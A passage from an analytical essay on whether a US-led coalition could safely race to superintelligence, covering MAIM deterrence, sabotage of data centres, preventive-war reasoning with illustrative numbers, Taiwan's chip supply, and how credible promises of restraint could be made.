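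Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to respond. More importantly, they deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws with vague words such as "reasonable" still influence what people do. If all other communication fails, a state can use an early act of minor sabotage to tell a rival that it has gone too far.

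They are right that some vagueness is compatible with deterrence. Delaney, who had criticized them, grants this in a later review of the debate for IAPS. He notes that no one knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down. But in these examples only the response is uncertain. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, and radar would show the jet crossing the border. With automated research, the two sides might disagree about whether the forbidden thing had happened.

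Events since then have strengthened Abecassis's objection. Coding agents took over much of the engineering at leading laboratories, and no government responded with open attacks. If Rendall and colleagues are right that an intelligence explosion may begin this way, laboratories have already moved part of the way to the red line without anyone treating it as a provocation.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at things inspectors can count, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power needed to train the best models. Rivals could monitor such a line and would have time to act, but states would have to give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least wait for them. His version would stop the coalition strategy near its beginning, whereas Hendrycks would let most development continue until research became fully automatic.

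### Whether sabotage would last

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would set a determined country back for long. It could rebuild its data centres, move training to other sites, spread a training run over many places, or put the most important machines underground. Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies along the way, so after an attack they can return to the last good one. The Stuxnet worm, perhaps the most famous sabotage software, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, but by his figures it probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both keep going at a slower pace.

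Hendrycks and Khoja think the projects are more fragile than this. They say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that a project could not protect itself against every kind of attack without falling behind in the research. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because it slows a bid for dominance and makes the riskiest methods less attractive.

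A war has since provided some evidence. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud computing company. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that about six months later the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and Amazon had given up on recovering data that customers had kept only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the company gave no date for recovery and that the Emirates was considering underground data centres.

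Cheap weapons can therefore disable a data centre for at least half a year, which fits the repair estimate in *America's Superintelligence Project*. But customers who had copies elsewhere kept their data, and an AI project could just as easily store its model weights in several places. The attacks also did little damage to the company as a whole, which had committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026. An attacker who wanted to stop American AI would have to hit many sites in a country with far better defences and a large nuclear arsenal.

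Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that governments saw missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that norms adapt to strategic realities. Within a year Iran had made such an attack, as part of what CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes as a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. This was hardly a test of MAIM, since Iran was not trying to prevent superintelligence and neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons, but it gives military planners a recent example to study.

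Sabotage can hurt the coalition strategy by using up the coalition's lead, even if the project continues. If an attack disabled half of the coalition's computing power for a year, and progress slowed in proportion, the coalition would fall six months behind schedule. A two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, and an eight-month lead to two months. This assumes that the coalition doesn't retaliate against the rival's data centres. If it retaliated and did equal damage, both projects would be delayed and the lead would stay the same, which is roughly what happened in the war games.

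Better AI hacking makes it easier to break into a rival's project, but it also helps defenders find and fix their own weaknesses first. If defenders gained the advantage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

### Whether the threat is believable

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, published the first detailed critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, on 13 March 2025, eight days into the debate. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. The threat would also weaken once a state reached superintelligence, because that state could probably prevent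 an attack. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity.

The RAND researchers also questioned whether a believable threat would work. The threatened government would lose its AI program whether it gave in or was attacked, so it may see little reason to give in.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning the race at 100, its project costs 10, and sabotage would cut the chance of success from 80 percent to 20. The project would still have an expected value of 20, twice its cost. Rivals would have to push the chance of success below 10 percent to deter the government by denial alone. But if the government also sees a 10 percent chance that sabotage will escalate into a war, which it values at a loss of 200, the additional expected loss of 20 makes the project not worth pursuing. Abecassis similarly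 concludes that denial is probably too weak to work here and that MAIM would have to rely on the threat of wider punishment, which is much more dangerous.

But a negotiated halt is better than this calculation implies, because the rival would presumably stop too. The government would lose its chance of winning but would no longer have to fear its rival winning. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If so, giving in to the threat is less bad than suffering the attack.

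Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some governments might race anyway. Even then, they say, threats of sabotage would force the racing state to spend money on protection and encourage it to use less alarming methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They don't think a state would go on at all costs if it expected sabotage. The RAND researchers call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the bid for dominance better, and that sabotage would be self-defence. In their view, pursuing dominance through superintelligence can even count as an act of war. Few governments would agree today, when companies train AI openly and sell it to the public.

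Threats of sabotage are hardest to believe when nobody could mistake the attack for an accident. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering such an attack on American data centres would have to consider that possibility, and might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the power grid to show that vague threats can deter, but the example also weakens their argument here, because a vague nuclear threat that has helped protect the grid might protect data centres too.

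Attacks on a nuclear power's territory are still possible. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to destroy bombers, some of them able to carry nuclear weapons, at air bases deep inside Russia. Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries had already been at war for more than three years. Delaney argues that a war between China and the United States over Taiwan would likewise make attacks on AI infrastructure seem much less outlandish.

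The lower steps of the escalation ladder are more plausible. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. Washington would have little basis for retaliating over a faulty cooling system or an unexplained error in a training run. Covert sabotage therefore seems fairly likely in a serious race, though it does less lasting damage than any other kind.

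### Later proposals for stability

In 2026 two of the three RAND critics helped to develop alternatives. Mazarr proposes an approach he calls Resilient Equilibrium in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He starts from a different assumption, that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others. It might write excellent software years before it made much difference in biology, where experiments take time and causes are hard to separate. No single moment would then give one country complete power over another, and no rival would face a last chance to attack.

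His proposal has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would greatly improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and on accidents and misuse. It would keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Fourth, and most important, the United States would become more resilient by dispersing, concealing and defending its AI infrastructure and preparing the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks.

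Mazarr thinks MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. In his view, the peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could always retaliate. He wants to recreate this condition by making AI programs too robust for a first strike to disable. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry, and better ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

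Hendrycks and Khoja want data centres to stay visible and vulnerable because they expect a fast breakthrough that rivals would need some way to stop. Mazarr expects progress to be too slow for anyone to need to stop it, so he wants to hide and harden the data centres. If he is right about the pace, hardening probably does make everyone safer. But if a fast breakthrough is possible, hardening takes away a rival's last peaceful assurance, and a rival that saw the hardening under way might act before it was finished. Mazarr admits that perceptions matter as much as reality, but he expects leaders on both sides to notice that progress is gradual.

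Even if Resilient Equilibrium worked, it would not make the coalition strategy viable, because its stability depends on nobody gaining a decisive lead and the coalition needs one. If an American government adopted the plan to protect a bid for dominance, it would still have the hardened data centres, but China would have good reason to doubt the plan's promises.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that, under either approach, both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a country might not know that its systems are already compromised.

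### What sabotage does to the coalition strategy

MAIM is both a prediction that states will threaten or sabotage a rival close to superintelligence and a recommendation that they organise these threats into a lasting system of deterrence. The objections about red lines, visibility and false alarms mainly count against the recommendation. They should not reassure the coalition much, since a system that fails because someone attacks by mistake is at least as bad for the coalition as one that works.

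In his review for IAPS, Delaney gives rough probabilities for the prediction, taking the United States as the leader. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplies these to get about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

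| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30 percent |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28 percent |
| China causes the delay and the United States presses on | 17 percent |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25 percent |

Delaney reports only the last figure, but the coalition should care about the last two rows together. On his numbers, it would have a 42 percent chance of suffering a serious delay. If all six claims each had a 90 percent chance, the plan's overall chance of success would be 53 percent. Lowering claim 4 to 58 percent, the chance of avoiding a serious delay, would reduce that to about 34 percent. Delaney's numbers are guesses, and the 42 percent somewhat overstates the danger to a coalition that was very far ahead, because a six-month delay would leave most of a two-year lead intact.

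The first row may be the most important in practice. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage, and Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. A coalition might therefore make a lot of progress before its rivals took it seriously. But it could hardly rely on this while its supporters wrote publicly about complete military dominance. Aschenbrenner's deal also depends on China recognising at some point that it is losing.

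Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States tries to deter rivals from interfering by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky but say it would keep a decisive American victory possible, and they aren't sure it is more dangerous than MAIM without clear red lines. However, dispersing and protecting the project would take money and time from research, and secrecy would make it harder to convince China that the United States had stopped to work on safety. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would then look to China like six more months of racing, and would leave the project exposed to attack for longer.

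## Whether a bid for dominance would bring preventive war

A preventive attack is force used now to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later. Claim 4 requires that the coalition's rivals never find such an attack worthwhile. Sabotage might delay the coalition without starting a war, but a rival that expected to lose everything could also decide to fight openly while it still had a chance.

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

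War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that can roughly foresee its result should do better by agreeing to that result without fighting. In 1995 James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which Robert Powell, another political scientist, later developed into a general explanation of war. A rising state can offer its rival a fair deal today, but it can't credibly promise to honour the deal once it is strong enough to take more, because no court would enforce the promise. If the rival expects to lose more later than it could gain from concessions now, it may prefer to fight.

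Some German generals thought this way about Russia in 1914. Russia's rearmament was due to finish around 1917, and that spring the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged the foreign minister to go to war before it did. Historians disagree about how much this reasoning influenced the decision for war. But a Russian promise never to use the larger army would hardly have reassured Moltke.

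A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows what the decision depends on. In each period, two states divide benefits worth a total of 1, such as territory, trade and control over their own affairs. Each state values the next period at 90 percent of the present one, the period after that at 81 percent, and so on, so an income of 1 per period forever is worth 10 today.

One of the states is close to superintelligence. If the other attacks now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning everything for good, and otherwise ends up with nothing. Either way, war damage reduces its payoff by 0.2 per period. Fighting is therefore worth (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9), or 3.

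If the state waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole 1 for the present period. Let q be the state's estimate of the chance that the rival's AI then leaves it with nothing. If the AI turns out to be less powerful than that, the state can still fight in the next period on the same terms, which is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, today. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 2.7(1 − q), while fighting now is worth 3. The state fights if q is above about 26 percent, so it may choose war even when it believes that the AI will probably not ruin it.

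| Cost of war per period | Value of fighting now | The state fights if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 17 percent |
| 0.2 | 3 | 26 percent |
| 0.3 | 2 | 44 percent |
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 63 percent |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | Never fights |

If the cost of fighting is 0.45, fighting is worth less to the state than a single period of peace, so the state waits even if it is certain that it will be ruined.

The war in this example is avoidable in principle. Even if the state were certain that the AI would overpower it, it would prefer peace if its rival gave it everything now and guaranteed it 0.23 in each later period. The rival would also be better off, because it would keep more than three-quarters of the later benefits without risking a war it might lose. But nobody can enforce the guarantee. Measures to reassure the threatened state can still help by lowering q. Patell and Guest think these measures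 would work best while that state is unsure what the AI will do, because they might then keep its fears below the level at which it would attack.

A nuclear war would surely cost more than 0.45 on this scale, but an attack on data centres would not be certain to cause one. If a nuclear war cost 1 per period and the attack had a one-in-five chance of causing it, the expected cost would be 0.2, and the threshold would again be 26 percent. Two leaders facing the same rival could therefore make opposite choices because they disagreed about what AI can do or how the rival would respond to an attack.

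Leaders also care about things this calculation omits. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasons for war to rapid AI progress, adds national pride. A government might refuse to trade some of its independence for a safer arrangement, on principle or for fear of looking unpatriotic.

### What RAND concluded about AGI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. Its framework has four main variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

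The first and last of these together determine q. A state can expect a rival to become much stronger without expecting to suffer for it. The United States overtook Britain around 1900, and Britain did not fight to prevent this, partly because it had come to see war with the Americans as very unlikely. The second variable matters as much. If the attack in the example had a 30 percent chance of success instead of 50, fighting would be worth only 1, and even a state certain of ruin would gain nothing by attacking.

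Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. To start a preventive war, leaders would have to expect a large shift in power, expect a hostile rival to exploit it, and think that force could stop the shift without unbearable losses. If AI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, leaders would also have time to catch up and less reason to fear a permanent disadvantage.

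The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Aschenbrenner asserts all four, so his case for racing would also give Chinese leaders, if they accepted it, a reason to attack. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he thinks the risk largely depends on whether national leaders come to believe in transformative AGI. He sees an awkward choice for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant is hard to defend.

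Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This may be partly because a state with a monopoly has already seen what AGI can do, and may have new weapons that let it attack with smaller losses and a better chance of success. If its chance of success were 80 percent and war reduced its payoff by 0.1 per period, fighting would be worth 7 in the example. The state would then attack if it saw more than about a 5 percent chance that its rival's AI would ruin it.

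The coalition would hold the monopoly. Aschenbrenner wants it to stop other countries from building superintelligence for as long as necessary, and Harris and Harris want American operations against Chinese projects from the first day. Even if China never attacked, the coalition might start the war itself. That prospect would also give China a reason to act earlier. RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, states the finding about monopolies in terms of preventive attacks instead of preventive war, which allows for attacks that do not escalate.

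### How likely a war is

Katzke and Futerman rate the danger of war higher than Burdette and Demelash do in their RAND paper, but the two papers start from different assumptions. Katzke and Futerman ask what would happen if governments accepted the case for racing to superintelligence. China would then hold most of the beliefs that the RAND paper considers dangerous. Burdette and Demelash leave open what leaders will believe. Both papers could be right if the risk is low now but would rise sharply once leaders held those beliefs.

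Rendall and colleagues take a position between these views. They give three reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program. And it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

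The first of these reasons is getting weaker. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which he repeated in 2026. He may mean only that AI is important to the economy, but a Chinese official could quote the slogan to persuade sceptical colleagues that the United States wants to dominate China.

Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, although the missiles would have changed the balance of power much less than superintelligence might. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because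 Kennedy accepted a serious risk of nuclear war but did not decide to start one. He chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that many of his advisers wanted, and the crisis ended in a bargain.

China might also prefer to let American companies build AGI first. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China could be a "fast follower", leaving the expensive early work to American companies and then using AGI more effectively. It would concentrate on stealing their research, and attacking them would be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. The fast-follower strategy fits what Chinese companies and officials were publicly doing in late 2026, but it works only if coming second is tolerable, which Aschenbrenner denies.

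The risk of preventive war is greatest at intermediate speeds of AI progress, because China would have no time to respond to an intelligence explosion that lasted a few days and little reason to respond to one that took decades. In a review for IAPS, Oscar Delaney argues that advances spread over months to years would probably give China time to notice and act. He thinks a sudden breakthrough, which could take China by surprise, is unlikely because progress has been steady.

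Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge one another. In her view, a faster and more open race might be more stable because everyone would know sooner where they stood. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because it encourages people to cut corners and because a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

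Powell's theory favors Brundage's side of this argument, at least about preventive war. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival for each small loss with a small concession. War becomes likely when power shifts so fast that nothing the rising state can offer now would be enough. Kreps's point about misjudgment still matters, because a state that overestimates its rival might attack to prevent a shift that would not have happened.

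A war could also start even if no state decided to fight to prevent AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that the race would speed up military automation and leave less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear power that was losing ground might hand some launch decisions to AI, despite recent assurances from several countries that people will stay in control. An adversary might manipulate that AI, or the people operating it might trust it too much. Fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to fire even if Fearon is right that such a strike would fail.

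On this evidence, China seems unlikely to start a war deliberately to stop American AI as long as its leaders doubt that superintelligence is near or would be decisive. But while they have those doubts, they would also have little reason to accept Aschenbrenner's deal.

### What states did about nuclear programs

Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival before it acquired nuclear weapons or built many more. American hawks who wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union met open resistance from their own government. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech proposing to start a war "to compel co-operation for peace", and the State Department disowned it. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had said he could destroy Russia's atomic bomb sites in a week. By the end of 1954 the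 United States had rejected preventive war in a formal statement of policy.

The United States came closer to acting against China. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about limiting or preventing China's nuclear program, possibly by force, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one a month later. By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and one of its diplomats asked how the United States would react, but the Soviets did not attack.

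Israel has been much more willing to use force. Its aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and neither strike led to a war. The Syrian program did not recover, but Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and by March 2026 Iran was at war again.

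The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a warning that states may act on mistaken beliefs about a rival's weapons. The Bush administration justified the invasion largely by saying that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were a danger. Inspectors later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

States have attacked nuclear programs in countries that did not yet have the bomb, and have held back from striking countries that did. This suggests that rivals would hesitate to attack a coalition whose leading member has thousands of nuclear weapons. But a coalition that intends to disable other countries' projects might see weaker states as safe to attack.

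The record is an imperfect guide to AI, though. American officials could accept a Chinese bomb because they expected to keep a far larger arsenal, and the Soviet bomb eventually left both superpowers able to destroy each other. A country that lost the race to superintelligence might have neither protection. The State Department favored restraint in 1964 because it expected a Chinese bomb to shift power only slightly, whereas advocates of the coalition strategy expect superintelligence to shift it greatly.

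An attacker would also have more ways to hit an AI program than to hit a reactor. Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, models, researchers and even investors as possible targets. Governments have used or considered nearly all the same methods against nuclear programs. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. Killing a few leading AI researchers would probably not stop a large company, but it could frighten others into leaving.

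### How Taiwan could link the race to a war

Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. A conflict over the island would therefore affect the AI race even if neither government was thinking about AI when the conflict began.

China could hurt the coalition's AI program without attacking American soil by blockading Taiwan. Suppose the coalition's stock of AI chips would normally double in a year. If a blockade stopped all new supplies, the coalition would finish the year with half the chips it had planned. Its research would continue on the chips it already had, but an eight-month lead might not survive a year without new ones.

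A blockade would hurt China as well. Its companies rent computing power abroad that runs on Taiwanese chips, and its economy depends on trade through the same waters. But American export controls have already cut China off from many of the best chips and encouraged it to make its own, so it would lose less if Taiwan's factories stopped.

In 2021 the political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories, so that China would capture nothing of value and would lose its own supply of chips. The threat works if China wants the chips, but if China mainly wanted to slow down an American superintelligence project, destroying the factories would achieve that aim.

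The export controls also have an uncomfortable precedent in the summer of 1941, when the United States cut off most of Japan's oil in response to its expansion in Asia. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and its leaders chose to attack while their navy still had fuel. China is in a much stronger position than Japan was, since it makes its own chips and the United States has repeatedly loosened the controls. But the tighter the controls become, the more they resemble an attempt to weaken China permanently, which gives China a reason to act sooner.

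New chip factories in the United States should eventually reduce the coalition's dependence on Taiwan. Until they can replace most of TSMC's output, though, they could give China another reason to act early. A Chinese government that saw a blockade of Taiwan as its best way to slow American AI would know that this option was becoming less effective each year.

A war over Taiwan that started for other reasons could spread to the two sides' AI industries. Mueller notes that either side might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to pressure its government or weaken its armed forces and economy. Such attacks would be much easier to justify during a war than in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, and this seems a more likely route to fighting than an attack over AI alone.

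### Making an attack less worthwhile

Mueller describes three general ways to discourage a preventive attack. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival something better than fighting. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Offers depend on whether rivals would believe the coalition's promises.

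Protection includes missile defences, concealment, stronger buildings and spare capacity, some of it perhaps in allied countries. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend several dispersed and hardened data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Protection doesn't depend on a rival believing any threat or promise. But an attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed, so protecting most of the system may achieve little. Some attacks take so few resources that a rival might try them even with a tiny chance of success.

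A state could also protect itself by striking the rival's means of attack first, but this would itself be a preventive attack and could start the war it was meant to avoid.

In April 2026 Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger expanded the case for protection into a plan called the AGI Rideout strategy. They took inspiration from the developments that made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable. Its two main parts are a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy would not slow AI development, and it aims to keep as many options as possible open once AGI exists.

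In the earlier example, the first part of this strategy, a resilient AI industry, lowers the chance that an attack on the United States would succeed. The second part, good defences against AI-enabled weapons, lowers the American estimate of q, so the United States has less reason to attack a rival that seems to be getting ahead. If both countries followed the strategy, each would gain less by attacking and face less danger if it waited.

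A coalition seeking dominance could easily adopt the first part, since it also wants its data centres to survive. The second part works against its plan, because if China could counter the weapons that American AI produced, it would have less reason to start a war but also less reason to accept the coalition's terms.

Protection through duplicate data centres and strict security also costs money and slows research long before anyone knows whether an attack is coming. Mueller observes that the more valuable a government thinks it is to develop AGI first, the more serious these delays will seem. The governments most likely to provoke a preventive attack may therefore be the least willing to accept delays to prepare for one.

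## Whether rivals would accept the winner's terms

Claim 5 is that rivals accept the terms the coalition offers. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, they would give up their superintelligence projects and follow the coalition's safety rules. In return, the coalition would leave them alone and share the peaceful benefits of its AI. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses, and they doubt that either would be easy.

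A rival that really had lost might accept quickly, since it would gain nothing by refusing. The coalition could also afford to be generous. If its members' economies grew tenfold from today's roughly $60 trillion a year, it could give away 5 percent of their output, or $30 trillion a year, which is more than China's whole economy produces now.

The coalition could break its promises whenever it liked, and a rival without its own superintelligence could do little about it. Governments that gave up weapons in return for promises have sometimes fared badly. Ukraine handed over the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 to improve its relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar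 Gaddafi. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads and Libya was far from having a bomb, so it isn't clear that refusing would have saved either government. North Korean officials have nonetheless cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

The coalition also has to decide when to make the offer. If it waits until it has won, its rival can hardly refuse, but the rival may already have attacked because it expected bad terms. If the coalition makes the offer earlier, the rival may still hope to catch up and see no reason to concede anything. An early offer also raises the commitment problem, since the rival has to believe a promise about what the coalition will do once it is much stronger.

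### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to trample anyone even if AI made it easy. The purpose of restraint, for them, is to spare the United States a preventive war, not to do China a favour. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

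They describe two obstacles. One, the power shift problem, is that the promise has to hold after AI has made the United States far more powerful, when penalties that look heavy today might hardly matter. Losing $1 trillion would hurt the American government now, but it would be a minor expense if the economy had grown a hundredfold.

The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. Chinese officials might trust the current American president and still worry about the next one, or fear that this one would become more aggressive once dominance was within reach. In 2015, for example, the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program, then withdrew three years later under a new president.

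### Costly signals

Friendly statements prove little, because an aggressive government would make them too. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive government would lose too much by imitating. Patell and Guest examine four kinds with a simple model, and a made-up example shows why most of them work badly here. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a war, dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and China cannot tell which government it faces.

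One kind of signal, called tying hands, increases the penalty for breaking a promise. For example, a president could vow in public to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a breach. In the model, an aggressive government keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 100. The penalty from public anger would probably be smaller. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if they gained from it, and other countries could not easily punish a state that no longer needed them.

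Sunk costs are costs a government pays now, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops is the usual example, because the expense shows that a government takes a dispute seriously. But sunk costs can't show that a government will be restrained, because an aggressive government would match whatever a restrained one was willing to spend. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and go on to gain dominance.

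Installment costs are paid in the future, again regardless of what the government does. One example is the upkeep of a military base abroad, which shows a lasting interest in defending the host country. But an aggressive government would accept this expense too while it waited to gain its advantage.

Reducible costs, which the government pays up front but recovers if it keeps its word, are more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. It could use them remotely as long as it behaved, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This penalty doesn't depend on what voters or allies think. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a country with superintelligence might take them back by force. It would at least have to strike its enemy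 and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking one.

### Making trampling impossible

Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible instead of only discouraging it. For instance, the United States could build only AI that refused to help design weapons for a first strike, even if the president asked. A rival that was sure of this would not need to fear a first strike with weapons designed by American AI.

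It could hardly be sure, though. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse such requests reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. Peaceful research might produce something that worked as a weapon. The AI might also help build a successor without the restriction. A restriction that carried over to every later model could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

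The guarantee could also apply to weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack. A missile could disable itself when it entered a particular country's airspace. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal. In negotiations over the rules for firing, each government would also want rules it secretly knew how to exploit.

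Another idea is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Even an automatic penalty may therefore need other governments to cooperate.

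The United States could take smaller steps now, such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, and requiring the Pentagon to tell more members of Congress about secret weapons that AI helped to invent. Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, though it would have to word the requirement carefully. An earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces for more than a week, but a first strike by AI might involve no troops and be over in a day.

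### When rivals are unsure

Patell and Guest think that if China were certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, a believable promise of restraint would be very hard to make. It might be possible with a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. But they consider such certainty unrealistic, and restraint needs to achieve much less if China has doubts.

In the earlier example of preventive war, a threatened state attacked if it saw more than a 26 percent chance of ruin. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60 percent chance that it would use it to trample China. The combined chance of ruin is about 29 percent, so China attacks. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 50 percent, the chance of ruin falls to about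 25 percent and China waits, even though it still sees an even chance that the United States would trample it if it could. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if China expects to catch up.

This is more encouraging for peace than for the coalition strategy. Restraint works best while rivals doubt that the United States will win, but Aschenbrenner's deal depends on convincing them that it will. China would therefore have to believe the promise in the situation where Patell and Guest think it is hardest to believe.

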